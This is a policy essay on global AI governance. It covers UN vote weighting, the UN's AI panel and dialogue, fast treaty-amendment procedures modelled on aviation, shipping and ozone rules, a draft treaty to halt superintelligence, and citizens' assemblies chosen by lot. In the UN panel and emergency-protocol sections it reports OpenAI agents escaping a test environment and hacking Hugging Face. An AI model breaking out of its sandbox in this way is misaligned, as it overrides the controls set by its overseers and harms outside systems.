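3. To give everyone equal influence, the larger country therefore needs 10 times the voting power of the smaller one, although it has 100 times the people. Voting power should grow with the square root of population.

Giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population roughly achieves this if the quota is set correctly. A formula by the Polish scholars Słomczyński and Życzkowski puts that quota at about 55% for the UN's current members. The table shows each state's share of the votes, using the same population estimates.

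| | One state, one vote | Square root of population | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 0.5% | 4.6% | 18% |
| United States | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Smallest 129 states together | 67% | 31% | 9% |

Weighting votes by the square root of population is an attractive compromise. The smallest two-thirds of states would lose their majority but keep enough votes that other states would have to seek their support. However, the mathematics behind it is weaker than it looks, because it treats citizens' votes as independent, when people in a country share newspapers, parties and grievances. In 2004, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi examined American and European elections and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, not to its square root. Their evidence suggests that weights proportional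 to population would be about fair. Penrose's argument also assumes that a government votes as most of its citizens want, which there is little reason to expect where citizens cannot remove it.

The scheme also faces political obstacles. Poland's government campaigned for square-root weights in the EU in 2007 and lost. The United States is unlikely to accept the 2.3% of the votes it would hold under the scheme, since it will not accept even a UN panel of advisers.

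### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution, adopted by consensus. The panel's 40 experts are to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, while the dialogue is for policy discussion and "consensus-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

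Consensus broke down over the appointments. More than 2,600 people applied or were put forward for the panel. AP (2026) reported that three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, reviewed them before António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 40. The United States complained that this process was not transparent and asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one Russian member of the panel. About 70 states did not vote at all.

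In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its AI panel by outvoting the country with most of the frontier developers, which it could not have done if it had needed consensus. It could risk this because the panel has no power over those developers. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) gives the panel's task as an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research. The members, who serve until February 2029, depend largely on what companies and outside researchers have already found out, but they can still be useful. In September they gave governments a common version of events by publishing an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

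The dialogue began in January 2026 with six months of consultations under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. IT-Online reported that the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, hoped the first session would be "AI's San Francisco moment", an allusion to the 1945 conference that drew up the UN Charter. The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives higher figures, over 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Even if his count was somewhat generous, the dialogue has done much to remedy the exclusion of the 118 states that the UN's advisory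 body described in 2024.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh it against the risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in compute, data, connectivity and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
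- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

Few governments would object to anything on this list, but they agreed on less than it suggests. The scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The statements from Japan and from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars found that access to the technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it, was the one theme that came up everywhere and might produce real commitments.

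The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a test, license a model or stop a release, and governments can first review their mandates in 2027 or 2028. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer, says that the power to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

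### Proposals and votes in late 2026

At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five had. Regroup Playbook lists what governments proposed:

- Britain wanted global principles.
- Türkiye wanted a UN convention.
- Singapore wanted a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements.
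- Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting.
- Austria wanted a legal instrument on autonomous weapons.
- Finland and Norway led a declaration, with more than 30 countries behind it, that AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control".

The voting rule would make only a limited difference to the two conventions. A conference can usually adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only states that then choose to join. President Trump told the Assembly that his government would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A convention could therefore pass with 150 votes and leave most frontier developers outside it, though it might still affect those that sell in countries that join.

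In 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI, but it later voted against a similar text, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation called the later text a step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Russia then proposed its own draft resolution on civilian AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. It backs the panel and the dialogue and affirms a central role for the UN. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), it also stresses the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, on which every member state sits, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Vedomosti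 reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.

The opponents mostly did not dispute the warning about monopoly. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. That seems a better objection than most, since a vote in New York gives a government little influence if it cannot afford to send anyone who understands the subject.

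Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said afterwards that most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries that wanted delay, but the 79 that supported the draft are about 41% of the membership. They included Brazil, China and India, though, which together with Russia have 39% of the world's people. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). If the votes there are the same, it will pass by simple majority. It would fail if the Assembly treated it as an important question, which would require two-thirds, or 91 of 136 votes. Companies would not have to change anything even if it passed.

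The day before the committee's vote, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* says he wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things themselves.

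The summit closed with a more cautious formal call for governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading if governments are to meet the 2027 deadline.

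Mottley made a more modest proposal that needs no vote. She complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wanted a switch that would let her government cut off an AI model in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of purchase. If a seller agreed, Barbados would have a means of refusal that most states lack. Barbados has little bargaining power as a market of some 280,000 people, though a group of Caribbean states buying together might have more.

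### Universal forums and clubs

Critics of the UN say that a body of 193 states can agree only on the lowest common denominator. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, nearly conceded this in Geneva when she called agreement among all the members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present climate.

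The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, and the UN dialogue can be compared fairly directly on child safety, where the G7 was clearly more specific. Its commitments in the summer of 2026 covered safety by design, chatbots that adapt to a child's age, and coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In their summary of the UN dialogue, the co-chairs ask only that governments consider the protection of children throughout an AI system's life.

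Defenders of the UN reply that a club lacks standing with the states it leaves out. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may treat it as a trade barrier, or as an attempt by rich countries to keep their lead, and they can host companies that want to avoid it. The Group of 77 and China has repeatedly asked for a fair part in shaping the rules on AI. France seems to have seen the problem, since it brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's discussions, but they took part as guests without a vote.

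How much the distribution of votes matters depends on which countries a rule needs to cooperate. A system for reporting AI incidents needs nearly every country, because an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers anywhere. A limit on training the largest models needs, for now, only the United States, China and a few others with large data centres, and those governments could impose it without consulting countries such as Zambia. Excluded countries would have no say in the limit, though they might well welcome it. The United States and China already made a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026.

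Weak texts are mainly a result of requiring consensus, though the critics also blame universal membership. The Assembly appointed its panel over the objections of the most powerful state in AI and did not make its decision vaguer to win that state's support, but it could not make that state cooperate. A universal body can adopt strong texts by majority vote, but powerful states may ignore them. If it needs every member's consent, it gets weaker texts that those states will sign. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UN to concentrate on cross-border problems, for example by monitoring incidents, and leave the rest to national or regional rules. This seems sensible, partly because powerful states give up less by helping to detect incidents and share information about them than by handing over decisions.

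Hosts of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have tried to avoid the choice. They invite a wide range of governments, and each government decides whether to sign the declaration. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 signed in New Delhi in 2026, including China and the United States. The commitments had to be voluntary to attract so many signatures. The series has no secretariat, no agreed way to choose the next host and no procedure for checking whether anyone kept the promises made at the last summit. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit.

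Civil society groups also want a seat alongside states. They had their own sessions in New Delhi, but the organisers did not let them in on the day the Indian prime minister spoke, when heads of state and company executives were present. Hickok and colleagues call the general situation a "participation paradox", in which such groups speak on more and more panels but still have no part in setting the agenda.

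The ITU went further in July 2026 by launching its AI for Good Global Commission. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. An open letter to the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, protested that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed it, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people AI has harmed. The commission cannot make rules, and its task is to widen access and build trust. But it gives Nvidia, which already has more influence over AI than almost any government, a place on a UN commission.

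## Procedures that let international rules change quickly

After governments vote to change a treaty, each usually has to ratify the change separately, which can take far longer than the vote. In October 2016 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, agreed to enlarge its council from 36 states to 40. The change needed 128 ratifications. *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (ATC News, 2026) reports that Ecuador provided the last one on 12 June 2026, nearly ten years after the vote. On the same day, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5.

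Urgent changes can take even longer. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the next May ICAO's members adopted a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. According to a note in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), the rule came into force in October 1998, and only for states that had ratified it. The time new treaties take varies more. The Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force. The aviation convention entered into force only 28 months after governments signed it in Chicago in December 1944. But Anthropic released frontier models in April and June 2026, and a company that kept up that pace would release 14 in 28 months.

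States have avoided this delay for technical rules by ratifying treaties that let a council or a meeting of the parties change the details later without another round of ratification.

### Aviation standards

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, on matters from pilots' licences to runway markings. Its council, a committee or an expert panel can propose a change. According to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, the Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical specialists, then examines the proposal, sends it to states and international organisations for comment, and reviews it again. The council needs a two-thirds vote, currently 24 of its 36 members, to adopt it. The whole process typically takes about two years, according to ICAO.

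The process speeds up after adoption. States have three months to register disapproval, and only a majority of all 193 members can stop the change. Otherwise it becomes effective about four months after adoption and applies four months after that, according to an ICAO chart. ICAO (2025) told its members in a letter that the council had adopted changes to the rules for air traffic services on 2 April 2025, and that they would take effect on 4 August unless a majority disapproved.

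A state can decline to follow a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its own practice differs, and ICAO then tells the other states. Under the treaty text published by PacLII, an online law library, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if they were issued under requirements that meet the international minimum. Other states may therefore refuse aircraft from a country that ignores an important standard.

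### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Under tacit acceptance, a new rule takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, switched to this procedure after the older one failed. Changes to its 1960 convention on safety at sea required consent from a large share of the parties, usually two-thirds in treaties of that period. IMO's *Conventions* says that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. Presumably, many governments never got around to replying.

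The convention that replaced it in 1974 treats silence as consent. Any party can propose a change to most of the technical rules, and the other states have at least six months to study it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting in the Maritime Safety Committee must then adopt it. After that, the change fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, but the committee can shorten this to one. The rule takes effect six months later, except in states that objected.

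The tonnage clause gives great weight to Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, small states where many foreign shipowners register their vessels. Together they account for fairly close to half of the world's tonnage.

Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, according to IMO. Governments adopted new rules on training seafarers in July 1995, and the rules took effect on 1 February 1997. The rules also gave IMO authority to check how each country trains and certifies its crews, so the quick procedure can transfer some power as well as update technical details.

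### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical they already control by a quick procedure called an adjustment. To control a new chemical, they need an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Any party can propose an adjustment, and the secretariat must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus but, if they fail, can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the biggest users. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and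 a majority of the other countries voting.

The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends the notice, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that objects has to comply or leave the treaty.

In November 1992, at a meeting in Copenhagen, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved rich countries' deadline for giving up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months later. The 1990 amendment, which extended the protocol to new chemicals, did not take effect for more than two years.

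### A lower reporting threshold for AI

Suppose that an AI treaty is already in force and that companies must report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the training uses. Experts then find that a model trained with just over 10²⁵ can carry out serious cyberattacks, so a government proposes lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. At its fastest, the shipping procedure would work like this:

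| Month | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A government proposes the change and the secretariat circulates it. |
| 6 | Two-thirds of the parties voting adopt it, and the time for objections starts. |
| 18 | The time runs out with objections from fewer than a third of the parties. |
| 24 | Companies must report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. |

The aviation procedure would probably take about 32 months. An adjustment modelled on those under the Montreal Protocol might take 16 months, if it took effect as quickly as the Copenhagen adjustment.

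By then the threshold would be out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match the model that alarmed the experts with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the new threshold, and would not have to report it. The parties could avoid this by agreeing to lower the threshold automatically by two-thirds every January unless they vote to stop it. Any delay would then leave the stricter rule in place.

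The right to object would also need some redesign. If the treaty copied the tonnage clause but measured compute instead, governments hosting half of the world's AI compute could block any change. The United States hosts 75% by a rough estimate, which would let it block changes alone.

All of this depends on states first ratifying the treaty. A framework convention like the one Singapore has proposed could be that treaty if it put the thresholds in an annex and included a quick way to change them. If the thresholds were in the main text, governments might need a full round of ratifications to change a single number.

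### A technical body under a political veto

Scher and his co-authors at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much faster procedure. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than some existing models took to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and developers could do smaller ones freely.

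An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. It would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body, and either government could veto that body's decisions. The Director-General would normally only propose rule changes. But if waiting posed a security risk, he or she could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

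The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training to about a seventh, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If researchers discovered another method with a similar gain, the Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. A company in Paris halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to stop. If China then approved the change and the United States did not, the old threshold would return after 30 days and the company could apply to start again.

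Unlike a shipping rule, which stays in force if governments do nothing, an emergency rule under the draft treaty expires unless both governments agree to extend it. This stops the technical staff from making permanent policy, but it also gives each government leverage. China could refuse to extend a sensible safety measure until the United States gave way on an unrelated dispute over chips. The draft could make this harder by keeping an emergency rule in force until both governments rejected it, though neither may want to give an international official that much power.

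### What speed costs in inclusion

Scher and his co-authors argue that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to consent to changes. Only the United States and China would sit on their council, and together they represent about a fifth of the world's people. Other states would have to obey the thresholds without voting on them, though the council could invite some of those states to its debates. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre. American companies would need China's approval too, so the draft would take a lot of power from them, but most of that power would go to the two states that already have the most influence over AI.

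The paper accepts that the scheme carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. If the danger is as great as the paper claims, excluded governments might well prefer this treaty to none. But the need for speed justifies a two-member council only for urgent decisions. The paper says the halt may have to last for decades, so the decision to lift it would not need to be made within 30 days and could be put to a vote of all the parties.

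A vote that includes many states can also produce binding rules within a year or so, if the states have agreed beforehand to accept the result. Every party to the Montreal Protocol could vote in Copenhagen, and the result bound them all ten months later. The enlargement of ICAO's council, by contrast, took almost ten years because 128 states each had to ratify it. Only decisions that cannot wait for a meeting need a small group.

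Treating silence as consent also excludes some states, though less obviously. Three months is a short time for a small ministry to study a technical amendment, and a government with two officials working on digital policy will in effect agree to nearly everything. A fund for technical advisers might help such countries more than extra votes would, and it would also partly address Zambia's complaint about the UN dialogue.

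ICAO gives states outside its council some protection. All members elect the council every three years, and the treaty requires them to give every major region a place on it. A state without a seat can join the discussion of any question that especially affects it but cannot vote. Scher's draft has no such elections, and the existing members of its council would decide whether to admit others.

### Triggers, emergency powers and expiry dates

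Governments can save time in an emergency by agreeing beforehand on how to respond. Regroup Playbook describes how bad data disrupted radar and radio links across the United States in late 2026. More than 3,500 aircraft landed safely over four hours, and international flights turned back or stayed on the ground under standing protocols, so nobody had to negotiate while the planes were in the air.

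A similar protocol for AI might have these parts:

- Trigger: an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face.
- Confirmation: a named technical body checks the evidence within 24 hours.
- Response: the developer cuts the model off from the internet and gives its activity logs to the governments affected.
- Expiry: the restriction ends after 14 days unless a wider group of states extends it.
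- Review: independent investigators publish their findings within 90 days.

The trigger is the hardest part to choose. Scher and his co-authors would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation instead. Computation can trigger a rule early but is only a rough guide to danger, while an incident is evidence of real harm but comes too late to prevent the first case. It would make sense to let computation trigger light duties, such as reporting and testing, and to suspend a model only after a failed test or an incident.

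False alarms are another reason to keep the first response short. Suppose regulators test 100 models a year and one of them is dangerous. If the test always catches the dangerous model but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, it will raise about three alarms, two of them false. A 14-day restriction on a safe model would be annoying but tolerable, while a permanent ban would be intolerable, and fear of one would give companies a strong reason to hide their results.

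Expiry dates don't work well if the people holding a power can renew it themselves. The main US law on export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going until 2018 largely by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. An international body could therefore let a small group impose a restriction but require a vote of all the treaty's parties to extend it, with a larger majority for each further extension. The treaty should also list what the small group may never do, such as handing one company's model to a rival, and citizens' assemblies could help set these limits.

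The review works best if the company tells investigators what went wrong. In aviation, pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report mistakes and near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Regroup Playbook suggests the same arrangement for AI companies. This protection might be harder to keep after an AI accident with many victims, who would want the evidence for their claims.

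### How far AI resembles aviation and ozone

Aviation and ozone regulation are popular models for AI governance because both had good results. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, says ICAO contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. *Architecture Without an Architect* calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But one or both benefited from three conditions: states agreed on the harm, states could identify the firms responsible, and those firms had other products to sell.

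AI only partly meets the condition that the harms are agreed on. No government wants air crashes, and few would defend AI-generated child abuse images or attacks on hospitals. Opinions differ far more on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and his co-authors, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, compares policymakers' position to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. She hopes the UN's scientific panel will supply common evidence.

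A disaster might produce agreement faster than a panel can. *Architecture Without an Architect* notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments might be willing to sign a treaty in the weeks after a disaster, and they could make better use of that time if they already had a draft with a workable way to change it.

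AI mostly meets the condition that firms be identifiable, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can afford them. This may not last. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in five years a developer could use about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a model trained at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would fall below the level at which the treaty requires any monitoring. Training would take around three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft restricts research into more efficient methods mainly for this reason, though its authors admit that such a restriction is normally a bad idea.

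The condition AI mostly fails to meet is the availability of substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out, and it could sell other coolants to the same customers. A company barred from training a more powerful model has no other product likely to earn as much. Scher's draft would let people keep using existing models and allow safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Users would keep many of the benefits, but this would do much less for investors who have already paid for the next generation of data centres.

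A company can file a required report and go on training, so a reporting rule doesn't force it to find a substitute for training. The quick procedures therefore suit reporting thresholds, test methods and categories of incident much better than a ban on frontier training.

Aviation also succeeded partly because negotiators left out the most divisive questions. In Chicago in 1944, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, and the United States, with its large lead in aircraft production, wanted open competition. They never fully settled this, and countries made separate deals on landing rights. Meanwhile, subcommittees agreed on the less divisive subjects of weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

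Regroup Playbook proposes the same division for AI. Safety rules would be universal, while bilateral deals and smaller coalitions would handle export controls and access to compute. This would make the universal rules easier to agree on, but they would leave out access to the technology, the common theme in Geneva. Most states would have no vote on who may buy chips, though they would gain one on how companies test their models and report accidents.

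## Assemblies of people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly consults a small group of ordinary people, whereas only governments vote in treaty bodies and UN forums. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. The OECD counted almost 600 assemblies up to November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. Those assemblies covered subjects from abortion to urban planning. Very few assemblies since then have dealt with AI.

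### From invitation to official reply

The German parliament's assembly on nutrition, which met in 2023 and 2024, followed the usual steps:

1. Invitation. Organisers write to a large random sample of people. Germany keeps its population registers locally, so the organisers first drew about 80 municipalities and then wrote to some 20,000 of their residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses this assembly's data to compare ways of drawing the towns and sharing out the letters.
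2. Stratified lottery. About 2,200 people volunteered. A computer drew 160 of them to match the population on age, sex, region, education and even the share of vegetarians.
3. Evidence. Experts and interest groups brief the members and answer their questions.
4. Facilitated discussion. Members talk in small groups, and a trained facilitator stops the most confident from dominating.
5. Drafting. The groups turn their ideas into recommendations, often with help from lawyers.
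6. Vote. Members vote on each recommendation. The German assembly passed nine and ranked free school lunches first.
7. Official reply. Whoever commissioned the assembly says what it will do. The German parliament debated the recommendations but had no duty to adopt any.

Organisers can carry out the first six steps very well and still change nothing if the official reply is only a polite letter.

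### Fair chances and a matching panel

Only about one in nine of the Germans who received a letter volunteered, and volunteers differ from other people. University graduates are especially likely to accept (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). Suppose that 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees but only 40% of the population does. A panel of ten that matches the population needs four graduates and six others. Each graduate then has a 5% chance of selection and each other volunteer has a 30% chance. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a 10% chance but would choose about eight graduates. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are impossible once organisers correct a skewed pool. Unequal chances also tempt people to lie, since a graduate who hid the degree would be almost six times as likely to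 be chosen.

Real assemblies have quotas for several traits at once. Older software tried to meet them by adding one member at a time and avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, LEGACY, on data from ten real lotteries. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance. In the largest, which chose 110 people from 1,727, the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteers had at most 0.03%. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

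LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance of being selected as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In a small example, a panel of two must contain one woman and one man, and one person under 40 and one over. Ana and Bea are younger women, Carl and Dan are older men, Eve is an older woman and Finn is a younger man. Either Ana or Bea can serve with either Carl or Dan, and Eve can serve only with Finn, so five panels are possible.

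| Method | Chance of each panel | Ana, Bea, Carl, Dan | Eve, Finn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All valid panels equally likely | 1/5 each | 40% each | 20% each |
| LEXIMIN, using few panels | 1/3 each for Ana and Carl, Bea and Dan, Eve and Finn | 33% each | 33% each |
| Same chances, as random as possible | 1/3 for Eve and Finn, 1/6 for each of the other four | 33% each | 33% each |

When LEXIMIN uses only three panels, everyone has the same chance of being chosen, but Ana can never serve with Dan, even though no quota forbids it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents algorithms for the other two methods. The one that makes all valid panels equally likely worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries, and its panels tended to include more varied combinations of traits, but it gives individuals less equal chances than LEXIMIN does.

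Their main argument is about trust. Each volunteer's chance of selection can be the same under many different lotteries, so with LEXIMIN the possible panels depend on details of the software. Only one lottery is as random as possible, so using it leaves organisers no room to favour anyone at this stage. Its result is also harder to predict, so it would be harder for a company to bribe members beforehand. But organisers still choose the quotas. An assembly on AI might have a quota for people who have never used a chatbot, and the size of that quota could affect the result more than the choice of algorithm.

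### A lottery for 8.2 billion people

If 100 members were drawn at random from the world's population, most countries would have no member. A country of 5 million people has 0.061% of the world's population, so its chance of having at least one member would be 1 − (1 − 0.00061)¹⁰⁰, or about 6%. On average, the members would come from about 40 countries, and India and China would have 35 seats between them. The chance of having no American member would be 1%.

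Organisers could change the design in several ways:

| Design | Chance that a country of 5 million has a member | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 members, pure lottery | 6% | About 150 countries have nobody |
| 1,000 members, pure lottery | 46% | About 80 countries have nobody, and costs are much higher |
| 100 members, regional quotas | About 6% if seats follow population | Extra seats for small regions make individual chances unequal |
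| An assembly in each country, each sending one member | 100% | Small states again have as much weight as India |

A larger assembly would also measure opinion better. If 55 of 100 members favoured a ban on some kind of AI, most of the world's people might still oppose it, because the margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 members the margin is about 3 points, so 55% support would probably reflect a majority worldwide, if the people who volunteered to serve thought like everyone else.

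Regional quotas help small regions more than small countries. Oceania has about 46 million people and would get half a seat if seats were allocated by population. If organisers guaranteed the region two seats, New Zealand's chance of having a member would rise to about 20%, but each Oceanian would have more than three times the average person's chance of selection.

*Federated Assemblies* (2024) proposes that two or more local assemblies form a parent assembly, which should reflect both its member assemblies and the people they represent. A global assembly could then grow from national, regional and issue-based ones. Far more people could take part, but seats in the parent assembly would still be scarce. If countries received seats by population, small countries would have to share a delegate. If 193 countries each ran an assembly for £500,000, the total would be nearly £100 million. Even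 with funding, some governments would not allow an assembly to operate freely.

A permanent assembly could let small countries take turns. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines how to represent small groups over successive panels while keeping large groups in every one. A country of 5 million would be due one seat in about every 16 panels of 100 people. If a new panel were chosen each year, the country would wait about 16 years for its seat, and the important decisions about AI might have been made long before then.

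However, a missing country matters less here than in a body of states. A randomly chosen Norwegian has no mandate to speak for Norway and may have more in common with a Canadian than with another Norwegian. A global assembly on AI probably needs people from a wide range of circumstances more than it needs people from every country. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists data-labelling workers, indigenous communities and people without internet access among those missing from current discussions. Reaching them would take local organisations as well as a good selection algorithm.

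### Two global assemblies on climate

For the Global Assembly of 2021, organisers picked 100 points on the world map at random, with densely populated places more likely to be picked. Local groups near each point found volunteers, and a final lottery chose 100 of them, from 49 countries. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters and technical help.

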